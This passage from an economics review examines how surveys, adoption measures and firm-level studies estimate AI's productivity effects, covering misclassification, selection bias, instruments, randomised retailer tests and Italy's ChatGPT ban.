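Executives answered the productivity question by choosing one of five bands, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted large effects as 7.5% and small ones as 2.5%, and calculated an average gain of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. The gain is in sales per employee, not TFP.

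This method could easily miss small gains. A firm's sales per employee can change by several percent in a year for many reasons, so an executive may not notice a 0.5% gain from AI and would then probably report no effect. If the 89% had each gained 0.5% without noticing, the true average would be about 0.7%.

A rough calculation from hours of use also suggests a larger gain. US employees in a related survey used generative AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week. If AI shortens tasks by 27%, the figure in Acemoglu's calculation, that work would otherwise have taken about 2.5 hours. AI would therefore save about 0.7 hours, or 1.7% of a 40-hour week, roughly six times the gain that US executives report. Workers may be using the spare time for something other than extra output, or the savings may be smaller in ordinary work than in experiments. Executives may also have a limited view of how their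 staff use AI, since 28% of executives never use it at work.

#### What they expect

The same executives forecast an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times what they report for the past three, although 60% still expect no effect. That is 0.47 points a year of labour productivity growth, or about 0.33 points of TFP growth if capital grows in proportion to output. The TFP figure is about five times Acemoglu's projection and half of Aghion and Bunel's, so the survey supports the view that gains are delayed more than the view that they will never come.

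Yotzov and colleagues point out that executives in these surveys forecast their own firms' sales and employment well. When one firm expects sales growth 10 points higher than another, its actual growth is typically only about 5 points higher, so expectations are informative but exaggerate the differences between firms. Executives are also more used to forecasting next year's sales than the effect of a new technology.

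The executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the same period, whereas US employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5% and productivity by 0.9%. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed US corporate executives, also found little sign of near-term job losses overall, though larger companies expected cuts.

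#### Newer figures from Britain

Adoption in Britain rose from 61% of firms in early 2025 to 71% by the winter, and executives' average weekly use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours. The reported gains seem to be rising too. In *Half a per cent in three years*, the business adviser Heaton (2026) describes Bank of England figures from the same panel of firms, published in November 2026. The firms now estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years, up from between 0.24% and 0.29% the previous winter.

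The Bank converts the new figure to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. The 1.9% that British executives expected over three years would require about 0.6 points a year, three to six times that rate. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the international survey every six months. Their June slides scheduled the second wave for May to July 2026, with plans to add firms in Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea.

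## Which firms count as AI users

In spring 2026, the US Census Bureau's business survey put AI use at about 17% of firms. The consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Baily and colleagues compare the two figures and think that differences in which firms answered probably explain much of the gap. Economists who compare the productivity of AI users with that of other firms can hide or exaggerate a real gain if they misclassify firms.

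Both figures have since risen. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports a Census figure of 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. McKinsey's was 89% in its May and June survey, so the gap is still more than 60 percentage points.

### Why the surveys disagree

The share of firms counted as AI users can depend heavily on a survey's wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then widened the question to "any of its business functions". *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag) reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 10% to 17%. The proportional increase was especially large in manufacturing. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) gives a rise there of 7.5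 points, or 159%, which implies that the share went from about 5% to 12%. Presumably many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the production line.

McKinsey has changed its definition too. In 2017 it counted only companies that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) counts companies that regularly use AI in at least one business function. That is close to the current Census question and perhaps a little stricter, so wording can't explain why McKinsey's figure is more than three times the Census figure.

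The samples are very different, though. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world GDP and reported the share of respondents, not of firms. The Census Bureau draws a representative sample of US businesses and gets about 20,000 responses to each two-week survey. Most of these businesses are tiny, since about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees.

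Large firms use AI more than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys, the last covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026, and got 40.7% for firms of that size, against 21 to 24% for firms with fewer than 50 employees. Even 40.7% is less than half of McKinsey's figure. Some of the remaining gap must exist because McKinsey's respondents work at much bigger companies. Some probably also exists because people at companies that use AI have more reason to answer a survey about it.

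#### Counting firms or counting workers

The reported share of firms using AI may count every firm equally or weight firms by employment. Suppose one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each don't. Then 10% of firms use AI, but the employment-weighted share is 91%. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers.

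The 78% that Yotzov and colleagues found for the United States is weighted by employment. Allen thinks that sampling and weighting are probably the main reasons why it is so far above the Census figure. The Census Bureau's own data suggest that they matter less than that. Multiplying Willison's averages for each size of firm by that size's share of employment gives

0.562 × 40.7 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.266 × 22.5 ≈ 34%

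Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) made a similar adjustment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, using Census data from late 2025 and early 2026. Their weighted estimate of AI use was 32%, compared with 18% of firms unweighted, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Weighting therefore accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%.

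Part of the remaining gap comes from the options executives were given. Yotzov and colleagues listed technologies ranging from language models to robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a firm could count as a user without any generative AI. Still, 54% used language models to generate text, and that share alone is well above 32%.

Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form. About 10 or 11% of Census respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. But even if all of their firms used AI, the rate would rise only from 18% to about 29%. Goldschlag also doubts this explanation, because small firms' leaders are the most likely to answer the Census survey themselves, and only about 18% of small firms reported using AI in early 2026. Allen suggests that executives may now feel some pressure to say they use AI. None of these explanations seems large enough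 alone, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

#### The wordings side by side

The Census series had another break on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. It also replaced the question's examples with new ones that mention generative tools for marketing, product design and coding. More firms answered "do not know" after the change, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

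| Survey | What counts as AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Annual Business Survey, 2018 and 2019 | AI or related technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition | 3–6% of firms |
| Census two-week survey, to November 2025 | Use in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks | About 10% of firms by September 2025 |
| Same survey, from 17 November 2025 | Use in "any of its business functions" in the past two weeks | 17.3% of firms in November 2025, 24.6% in early October 2026 |
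| Same survey, from 19 October 2026 | The same, with "Super Intelligence" in place of AI | More "do not know" answers |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% of respondents |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US, November 2025 | Any technology on a list that includes language models and robotics | 78%, weighted by employment |
| European Investment Bank | "Big data analytics and artificial intelligence", as one item | No separate figure for AI |

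The European Investment Bank's question is the hardest to interpret because a retailer that studies loyalty-card data with ordinary statistics could truthfully answer yes without using any AI. Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate for European adopters depends on this question.

### Light use, hidden use and unused subscriptions

A yes-or-no measure treats a firm where three people tried a chatbot the same as one that rebuilt its claims department around AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 44% of the organisations that use AI were scaling it across the enterprise, and the rest were still experimenting or running pilots. Goldschlag reports a similar result from Bonney and colleagues, who found that 71% of firms where AI had taken over some of the employees' tasks said it had taken over only a small number.

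Surveys also show that 41% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

Workers also use tools that their employers don't know about or haven't approved, and surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that this was common. Allen doubts that it still affects the statistics much, because executives now report such high adoption. But it may still matter, judging by Census figures. In late 2025 and early 2026, about 32% of workers were at firms that reported AI use to the Census Bureau. Even if all of them used generative AI, the 41% figure would leave 9% of workers using it at firms that the bureau doesn't count as users. The 9% is rough because the two surveys cover somewhat different groups of workers. Some of these firms may know about the use but think it too minor to report, a problem that Census researchers Dinlersoz, Foster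 and colleagues (2025) also describe in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*.

Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, tracks which of its customers pay for AI products. The share rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, and to more than half by September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A payment is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but it doesn't prove that anyone uses the product. Ramp's records also miss free chatbots and AI features in software that a firm already had. Ramp's customers aren't representative of US businesses, so the share isn't a national adoption rate.

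### Inventing AI, buying it and being valued for it

Babina's 2026 review draws three distinctions that explain why other measures also disagree: whether a firm invents AI or uses it, whether it builds its own capability or buys from outside, and whether a dataset records what the firm does or what investors believe about it. A bank that pays for an AI service to check loan applications is a user but not an inventor, and it may not employ any AI specialists.

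| Measure | What it mainly captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Invention inside the firm | Firms that use other people's AI; inventions kept secret |
| Publications | Research inside the firm | Researchers whose employers don't let them publish |
| Job postings | Plans to build AI or use it | Jobs that nobody filled; tools bought from outside |
| CVs | Employees with AI skills | Tools bought from outside; skills that employees don't list |
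| Spending records | Purchases | Free tools; whether anyone uses what the firm bought |
| Surveys | Use, whether built or bought | Use that the respondent doesn't know about or thinks too minor |
| Share prices | Investors' expectations | Whether the firm has changed anything |

Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, find that 70% of German firms using AI in 2023 had bought it from others, up from 60% in 2019, while around 15% had developed it themselves. A researcher who identified German AI users by their patents would therefore miss most of them and put them in the comparison group of non-users.

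Job postings are becoming harder to interpret. Baily and colleagues report that 31% of US job postings in the information sector mentioned AI and related skills in May 2026, up from 10% in 2021. A decade ago such a posting usually meant that a firm wanted someone who could build a machine-learning system, but now it may only mean that the firm wants someone comfortable with a chatbot.

### How wrong labels shrink an estimate

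Suppose that AI really raises a firm's productivity by 4%. A researcher has a list of adopters, but only half of them really use AI, and so do 10% of the firms not on the list. The listed firms are on average 0.5 × 4 = 2% more productive because of AI, and the others are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4% more productive. The researcher measures the difference, 1.6%. In general,

measured gap = true effect × (share of listed firms that use AI − share of other firms that use AI)

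With these errors, the measured gap is 40% of the true effect, so a 4% gap measured with the same list would imply a true effect of 10%.

The formula also helps to choose between broad and narrow questions. Suppose 20% of firms use AI heavily and gain 4%, while light users gain nothing. If 80% of firms, including all the heavy users, say yes to a broad question, only a quarter of the firms counted as users are heavy users, and the measured gap is 1%. If only half of the heavy users, and no other firms, say yes to a narrow question, 11% of the firms counted as non-users are heavy users, and the measured gap is about 3.6%. When heavy use is rare, counting many light users as AI users shrinks the measured gap much more than missing some heavy users does. A question like McKinsey's is therefore a poor way to find productivity gains, even if its 89% is correct.

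When most firms benefit from AI, a study that misses many of the users will understate the gain. If 80% of firms gained 4% from AI and the researcher's list included only a quarter of them, three-quarters of the comparison group would also be users, and the measured gap would be only 1%. This problem will grow for studies that identify users by patents or specialist staff as generative AI spreads.

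### When wrong labels inflate an estimate

The 1.6% result assumes that the errors are unrelated to productivity. They may not be, because managers of successful firms may be more willing to describe ordinary software as AI. In the same example, suppose that the half of listed firms that don't use AI are 6% more productive than average for other reasons. The listed firms are then ahead by 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5% and the others by 0.4%, so the measured gap is 4.6%, which is more than the true effect of 4%.

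The European Investment Bank's question could produce a similar error. If data analysis raises productivity without AI, a researcher who uses the question will credit AI with some of that gain.

Instrumental variables can make the problem worse, because the method divides a difference in productivity by a difference in recorded adoption. Suppose being near a university strong in AI raises true adoption by 10 percentage points, and so raises average productivity by 0.4%. Dividing 0.4% by 0.10 gives the true effect of adoption, 4%. But if the survey detects only half of the users, recorded adoption rises by just 5 points, and dividing 0.4% by 0.05 gives 8%. If US plant managers' answers understated how much AI use differed between plants, the same error exaggerated the 44% loss that McElheran and colleagues estimated.

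Patents and elite hires identify the firms most committed to AI. Even if all of these firms do use AI and the estimated gain is correct for them, it overstates what a typical user gets from a few subscriptions.

### Which firm studies cover generative AI

Most firm studies end before businesses began to use generative AI widely.

| Study | Period | How it identifies AI | Evidence on generative AI |
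|---|---|---|---|
| Branstetter and Hovy | Patents to 2018 | Patents | None |
| Babina, Fedyk and colleagues | 2010–2018 | CVs | None |
| Acharya and colleagues | 2011–2021 | Installed software | None |
| Gao and Feng | 2010–2021 | Words in annual reports | None |
| McElheran and colleagues | 2012–2021 | Surveys | None |
| Vu and colleagues | To 2022 | Survey | None |
| Baviskar and colleagues | 1990–2024 | Patents and hires | Very little |
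| Aldasoro and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Survey | Some, combined with predictive AI and data analysis |
| Babina, He and Jiang | 2018–2024 | CVs | Some, combined with machine learning |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Three years to winter 2025–26 | Survey | Most direct, but combined with other AI |

None of the ten studies both isolates generative AI and measures TFP, even those with recent data. Baviskar and colleagues measure the gain five years after a firm files its first AI patent. Their data end in 2024, so those firms must have filed by 2019, before businesses had wide access to generative AI. In the two studies labelled "some", businesses had that access for only the last two years or so of the data. Yotzov and colleagues cover the right years, but they report executives' own estimates of the change in sales per employee rather than TFP.

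Applying the older results to generative AI requires assuming that "AI" meant roughly the same thing then, which looks doubtful. Dinlersoz and colleagues explain that the 2018 Census survey asked about ten advanced technologies, and that researchers counted five of them as related to AI, including automated guided vehicles and voice recognition. Some early voice recognition followed hand-written rules, which few people would call AI today. The survey's answers described 2017, and when the Census Bureau repeated the questions in 2021, the answers described 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

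The other assumption is that similar firms are adopting generative AI. Predictive AI usually needed good data and people who could build a system, so the few firms that reported using it had probably made a serious investment. A firm can now start using generative AI in an afternoon. Czarnitzki and colleagues find that German firms adopting generative AI are particularly likely to be young, employ many graduates, export and do research. Firms that use only generative AI are less often in industries where technology changes quickly. The older studies may overstate the gain for a typical user today because their adopters were more committed. The factory losses may not carry over either, since a chatbot disrupts production much less.

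Researchers can identify generative AI use more precisely than these studies do. Goldschlag describes work by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who looked for firms advertising for "GenAI integrators", people hired to bring the technology into a business. They used the list to study junior hiring, not productivity. The Census Bureau's latest supplement, which began in November 2025, names ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as examples of generative AI. It asks separately whether employees used generative AI and what they used it for, from writing emails to debugging code.

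## Whether AI raises productivity or productive firms adopt AI

Aldasoro and colleagues find that European firms that use AI sell about 16% more per employee than firms of similar size and age in the same country and industry. The gap shrinks to 2.8% once they also adjust for each firm's assets, profits, debt and investment. Most of the 16% therefore reflects the kind of firm that adopts AI, and some of the remaining 2.8% may too.

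### Why AI users differ from other firms

Better-run firms are more likely to adopt AI, which economists call selection. In the survey that Aldasoro and colleagues use, 71% of AI users have a formal system for tracking performance against targets, compared with 46% of other firms. AI users are also more innovative and more likely to issue shares or bonds. Cheap chatbots don't seem to have changed this. Czarnitzki and colleagues estimate that German firms that did research continuously were about 35 percentage points more likely to use generative AI in 2025 than similar firms that didn't innovate, and the difference for AI in general was almost the same.

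Productivity can also affect adoption directly, which is reverse causation. A firm that has had a good year can afford new software, so a researcher may credit AI with success that came before it. Conversely, a struggling firm may buy AI in the hope of recovering, as some of the US factories may have done.

A further problem is that firms often buy AI together with cloud software, databases and training. A researcher who records only the AI will attribute the effects of everything else to it:

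estimated gain = true gain + effect of the other investment × (share of AI users that made it − share of other firms that made it)

If cloud software raises productivity by 10%, and 60% of AI users but only 30% of other firms have it, AI users will be about 3% more productive even if AI has no effect. Attributing such gaps to AI seems to be a common error. Czarnitzki and colleagues describe a study of firms in OECD countries in which AI users had 4 to 15% higher sales per employee, but the gap narrowed after the researchers adjusted for other spending on information technology.

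### What each remedy assumes

The simplest remedy is to add controls, comparing AI users with non-users that match them on measured traits such as size and industry. This works only if the researcher has measured every trait that affects both adoption and productivity, and nobody has a good measure of a manager's judgement. Adding too many controls can also bias the estimate. If a firm's software budget includes its AI spending, comparing firms with equal software budgets removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

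Fixed effects remove a firm's permanent advantages, even unmeasured ones. An event study also compares adopters with other firms in each year before and after adoption. If the two groups' productivity moved in parallel before adoption, researchers assume that it would have continued to do so without AI. That assumption would fail if a new chief executive reorganised the company and bought AI in the same year, and the earlier data would not show the problem.

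Researchers can check in their data that an instrumental variable changes adoption, but they have to argue that it affects productivity in no other way. A valid instrument can raise or lower the estimate, so a change in the estimate doesn't show whether the instrument worked. Suppose AI raises productivity by 4%. A simple comparison might show 9% if strong firms tend to adopt it, or 1% if weak firms do, and a good instrument would move either estimate to 4%. The instrumented estimate also covers only firms whose adoption decision the instrument changed, and they may gain more or less than the average adopter.

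Random assignment avoids most of these problems. If chance decides who gets AI, the two groups differ beforehand only by luck, and those differences are usually small in a large sample. The remaining assumption is that one group's use of AI doesn't affect the other group, which is false if the two groups share their work or compete for the same customers.

### European firms and their American matches

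Aldasoro and colleagues use an annual survey of about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States. They pool the surveys from 2019 to 2024 and compare different firms with one another, so they can't use fixed effects. Instead, they replace each European firm's own answer about AI with a prediction from American firms:

1. They sort firms by industry and size.
2. Within each group, they find the five American firms most similar to the European firm in investment per employee, whether it innovates, whether it has issued shares or bonds, and whether it has a formal performance-tracking system.
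3. If at least three of the five American firms use AI, they label the European firm an adopter, whatever it does in reality.
4. They estimate how sales per employee differ between firms with and without the label.

| Adjustments | Firm's own use of AI | Label from American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Country, industry, year, size group and age group | 16.2% | 15.6% |
| The same, plus assets, profits, debt and investment | 2.8% | 4.1% |

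They interpret the 4.1% as the causal effect of AI. They reason that American firms work under different institutions and policies, so their use of AI should be unrelated to conditions in Europe. This deals with one form of reverse causation, since a good year at a Dutch firm can't make an American firm adopt AI.

But the Dutch firm's own traits determine which American firms it matches. Suppose two Dutch firms are identical except that one has a performance-tracking system. American firms with such systems are 12 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms, so the Dutch firm with the system is more likely to get the label, even if it has never used AI. Apart from industry and size, the label depends only on the European firm's four matching traits, so it is not independent of that firm.

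That would be harmless if the four traits affected productivity only through AI, but Aldasoro and colleagues chose them partly because earlier research linked such traits to both AI adoption and productivity. Their final regression adjusts for investment, but not for innovation, performance tracking or share and bond issuance. Suppose performance tracking raises productivity by 10% for reasons unrelated to AI, and labelled firms are 40 percentage points more likely to do it. The formula for omitted investments would then give a gain of 4%, almost the whole estimate, even if AI had no effect.

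The paper's own results suggest that the label contains more than AI use. Firms that actually use AI are 3.5 percentage points more likely than others to introduce something new to the firm. For firms with the label, the difference is 7.8 points. The label probably has the stronger link to innovation because it is a prediction of AI use that already includes innovation.

The first row of the table points the same way. The gap barely moved from 16% until Aldasoro and colleagues added the other controls, so those controls account for nearly all of the reduction. If the American matches had removed selection, the gap should have fallen well below 16% before then. Aldasoro and colleagues also show that the match is close, since it cuts the difference in investment between European and American firms from 8.2% to 0.8%. But a closer match makes the label depend more on the European firm's own traits.

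Even if the label is a valid instrument, the 4.1% is the difference between firms with and without it, not the effect of adopting AI, because some labelled firms don't use AI. If the label made a firm only 20 percentage points more likely to use AI, the usual instrumental-variable calculation would divide 4.1% by 0.20, giving an estimated effect of about 20%. The 4.1% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 7.8%, so the rise from 2.8% to 4.1% may be noise.

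The estimated productivity gain from AI is 7.9% at firms with at least 250 employees and 4% at those with 50 to 249, while smaller firms show no statistically significant gain. Firms that spend more on training also gain more from AI. Both patterns are plausible, but a firm that trains its staff well may also be better managed in other ways.

These figures measure sales per employee, so none of them is a TFP estimate. The controls weaken Aldasoro and colleagues' inference from unchanged employment that the gain comes from capital deepening. The 4.1% estimate compares firms with equal total assets in the previous year, so capital that a firm already had can't explain much of it.

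The safest conclusion is that European firms that use AI sell perhaps 3 or 4% more per employee than firms with similar measured characteristics, and that some of the difference may come from AI.

### German firms and a very large estimate

Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, come closer to measuring TFP. Their data cover 5,851 German firms, 409 of which used AI. The data are from 2018, so they are about predictive AI. The researchers estimate how much more AI users sell than firms with the same number of employees, the same capital and the same purchases of materials and services. This is a form of revenue-based TFP.

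The gap is 13.9% before Czarnitzki and colleagues add controls. Adjusting for industry, age, research, new technology and past spending on software reduces it to about 5.5%, which is only weakly significant. They point out that the software spending may include AI, so this estimate could be too low.

They then use three instruments together:

- the number of firms in the same industry that had introduced AI
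- the firm's past spending on innovation per employee
- whether resistance inside the firm had delayed or stopped innovation projects

The estimate rises to between 1.18 and 1.23 in logarithms, which would mean that AI users sell more than three times as much as other firms with the same inputs. Czarnitzki and colleagues call this "somewhat high". Giving more weight to non-users that resemble AI users lowers it to between 0.30 and 0.33, which is still a gain in sales of more than a third.

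Past innovation spending is a doubtful instrument because it should also raise productivity by giving firms better products and processes. Czarnitzki and colleagues control for whether a firm does continuous research and whether it has acquired new technology, but both are yes-or-no variables, so they don't measure how much the firm spent. In their data, an extra €10,000 per employee a year makes a firm about 3.3 percentage points more likely to use AI. Suppose this spending also raises productivity by 1% in other ways. Using this instrument alone would then overstate the effect of AI by about 30 percentage points (1% divided by 0.033).

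Czarnitzki and colleagues used staff resistance as an instrument, expecting it to reduce AI use, but firms reporting resistance were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI. Perhaps staff can resist innovation only at firms that attempt it, in which case reported resistance mostly identifies innovative firms. A standard test finds no conflict between the three instruments, but it would not detect a bias they share, and all three may favour innovative firms.

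Czarnitzki and colleagues also compare each firm's growth between 2017 and 2018, which removes the effect of its permanent advantages. Sales at AI users grew 1.2% more than their inputs would predict, or 6.2% more with the instruments. The regression treats any firm that used AI in 2018 as having invested in it recently. The 1.2% is the most credible of these figures because it doesn't depend on the instruments or on permanent differences between firms, but a single year's growth can easily reflect something other than AI.

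Instruments also greatly enlarged the estimate in the study of US factories, where the loss grew from 1.33% to 44%.

### Randomised tests at an online retailer

A large cross-border online retailer ran seven randomised experiments with generative AI between September 2023 and June 2024. Researchers could measure sales in five of them.

| Use of generative AI | What the comparison group got | Change in sales |
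|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic reply that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | +2.1% |
| Writing marketing messages | Mostly standard human messages | +1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Writing titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | −4.5%, not distinguishable from zero |

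In the other two, the company reported that AI raised its success rate in payment disputes by 15% and customer satisfaction with translated chats by 5.2%. Customers who saw AI-generated material didn't return more products or leave worse ratings.

The chatbot replaced an automatic message, so the 16.3% figure measures the value of having any help at all. In another test, customers who got AI help with human backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by people, a weakly significant result. The 16.3% also applies only to customers who asked a question before buying. They spent an average of 27 cents more than the comparison group, or about $8,000 in total for the roughly 30,000 customers who got the chatbot in the two-month test. For the whole company, the 2.9% gain from better search probably matters much more, because nearly every customer uses search.

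The marketing test shows that random assignment doesn't remove noise. It included 13.7 million customers, but only about one in 600 bought anything on the day the researchers analysed. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on sales runs from about −5% to +8%.

An early version of the analysis treated the increases in sales as increases in TFP. By the growth-accounting equation, if capital, labour and prices stay the same, any growth in sales must be growth in TFP. The researchers argued that these conditions roughly held because the retailer already had the computers it needed and didn't change its staffing.

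That seems too generous, because the extra sales came from more customers buying, not from larger orders, so there were more parcels to pack and deliver. If packing and delivery use half of the retailer's labour and capital, and that half grows in line with orders, a 2.9% rise in sales would be a TFP gain of about 1.5%. Even if warehouse workers had spare time during a nine-day test, the company would eventually need to hire more of them. Some of the extra sales may also have come from rivals, which would raise the retailer's TFP more than the economy's.

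### Earlier evidence from customer support

The best-known workplace evidence on generative AI comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Acemoglu's calculation takes its 14% figure from this study. In the published version, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). Novices and less skilled agents gained about 30 to 34%, while the most experienced gained little.

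A staged introduction is weaker evidence than random assignment, because managers may choose which teams go first. But agents with and without the assistant did the same work for the same company, which rules out most of the differences between firms that complicate the European and German studies. Randomised studies of other jobs have also found sizeable gains. In field experiments with 4,867 software developers, Cruces and colleagues found that those with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks.

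### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. The ban is useful to economists because it applied to the whole country at once, so firms did not choose whether to lose access. Researchers can compare Italy with its neighbours before and during the ban, assuming the countries would otherwise have changed in the same way.

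Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work improved. On the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity.

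Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that novices had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The finding may not apply to current models, which make far fewer mistakes in code.

The result also changed between versions of the research. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version, reported that Italian developers' output, measured by software releases, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Releases are rarer than other activity on GitHub, and the later version replaced this result.

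Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite effect for novices. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks: eight before the ban, four during it and four after. Output, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower without ChatGPT, and the loss was largest for novices. Developers also started using fewer new programming languages. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more.

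Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kreitmeir and Raschky to the short window in that study, because software projects take weeks to move from design to testing. A longer window, like the one Bonabi and colleagues use, is better for measuring output, but it allows more time for something unrelated to change in one country. The studies also use different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, which misses a programmer who works every day but gets less done.

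Both studies estimate the effect on all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If 30% of them relied on it, a 6.4% loss across all developers would mean that those users lost about 21% on average. The ban may understate the effect of losing AI completely, because Italians could still use GitHub Copilot or get around the ban with a virtual private network.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed firms by about 9% during Italy's ban on ChatGPT. Olin Business School's article announcing the work, *A cautionary tale* (2023), describes this as a loss of productivity, but the researchers measured share prices.

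Four weeks of lost output can't explain a 9% fall in company value. For a company worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a full month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules across Europe, or the exposed companies may have fallen in value for other reasons. The fall is evidence about investors' expectations, but little evidence about TFP.

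### From tasks to whole firms

An experiment on one task measures only part of a firm. Suppose customer support makes up 5% of a company's costs. Agents who resolve 15% more issues per hour need 13% fewer hours for the same work, so the company saves about 0.65% of its costs. It saves this much only if it employs fewer agents or gives them other useful work. Similarly, developers who write code faster don't help the firm much if the code then waits longer for review.

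The tasks in these experiments aren't typical either. The retailer's managers chose the seven uses they considered most promising, so the average result probably overstates what AI would do across the rest of the business. They also tested each use separately, and few customers took part in more than one test. If better search and a chatbot work especially well together, the tests wouldn't measure that benefit.

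Experiments also tend to begin once the tool is ready. The retailer spent part of 2023 training its models and planning the tests, and the comparison of sales leaves out the cost of that work. Firms that have to reorganise their work or clean up their data may spend much more, and these costs could produce the productivity J-curve. An experiment that lasts a few weeks can't measure them or the gains that may follow.

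Researchers can run randomised experiments on entire firms if the firms are very small. In a study that Cruces and colleagues summarise, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost.

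If larger firms respond in the same way, selection would remain a problem even after economists had correctly estimated the effect on current adopters. The firms that benefit most would adopt first, and the gain would shrink, or become a loss, as weaker firms adopted AI.

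## What productivity measures record and miss

Even when researchers agree that AI caused a gain, its size depends on what they count as output. The two estimates for European adopters are close, at 4% for sales per employee and 3.4% for value added, but measures of the same firm in the same year can differ by much more or have opposite signs.

### The same firm under four measures

Suppose a company with ten workers makes 1,000 chairs a year and sells them for $1,000 each. Its sales are $1 million. It spends $400,000 on wood, electricity and services from other firms, so its value added is $600,000. Sales per worker are $100,000, and value added per worker is $60,000. Revenue-based TFP compares sales with labour, capital and purchases combined. Physical TFP compares the number of chairs with the same inputs.

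| What changes | Sales per worker | Value added per worker | Revenue-based TFP | Physical TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices rise by 5% | +5% | +8.3% | +5% | 0 |
| The company makes the same chairs with 10% fewer purchases | 0 | +6.7% | +4.3% | +4.3% |
| It buys a $20,000 AI subscription that has no effect | 0 | −3.3% | −1.9% | −1.9% |
| It buys the same subscription and makes and sells 4% more chairs | +4% | +0.7% | +0.5% | +0.5% |

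In the first row, the company might have used AI to find customers who will pay more. It makes no more chairs than before, yet three of the four measures rise. Few datasets record physical output, so researchers usually divide sales by an average price index for the industry. That removes general inflation but not one company's price rise. If AI helped design a better chair, though, the higher price may reflect a real gain, which a count of chairs would miss.

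In the second row, AI might have reduced wasted wood, which improves efficiency but leaves sales per worker unchanged. A study that measures only sales per worker, as many do, can't detect this improvement.

The last two rows show how AI subscriptions affect the figures. National accounts and the Bureau of Labor Statistics generally treat software subscriptions and cloud computing as purchased inputs, like wood or electricity, and subtract their cost from value added. In the fourth row, the extra chairs bring in $24,000 after materials, and $20,000 of that goes to the AI company. Sales per worker rises by 4% because that measure doesn't subtract the subscription cost. If the chair company had bought servers and run its own AI, the cost would count as capital investment. Value added would be higher, and a TFP calculation would subtract the contribution of the extra capital.

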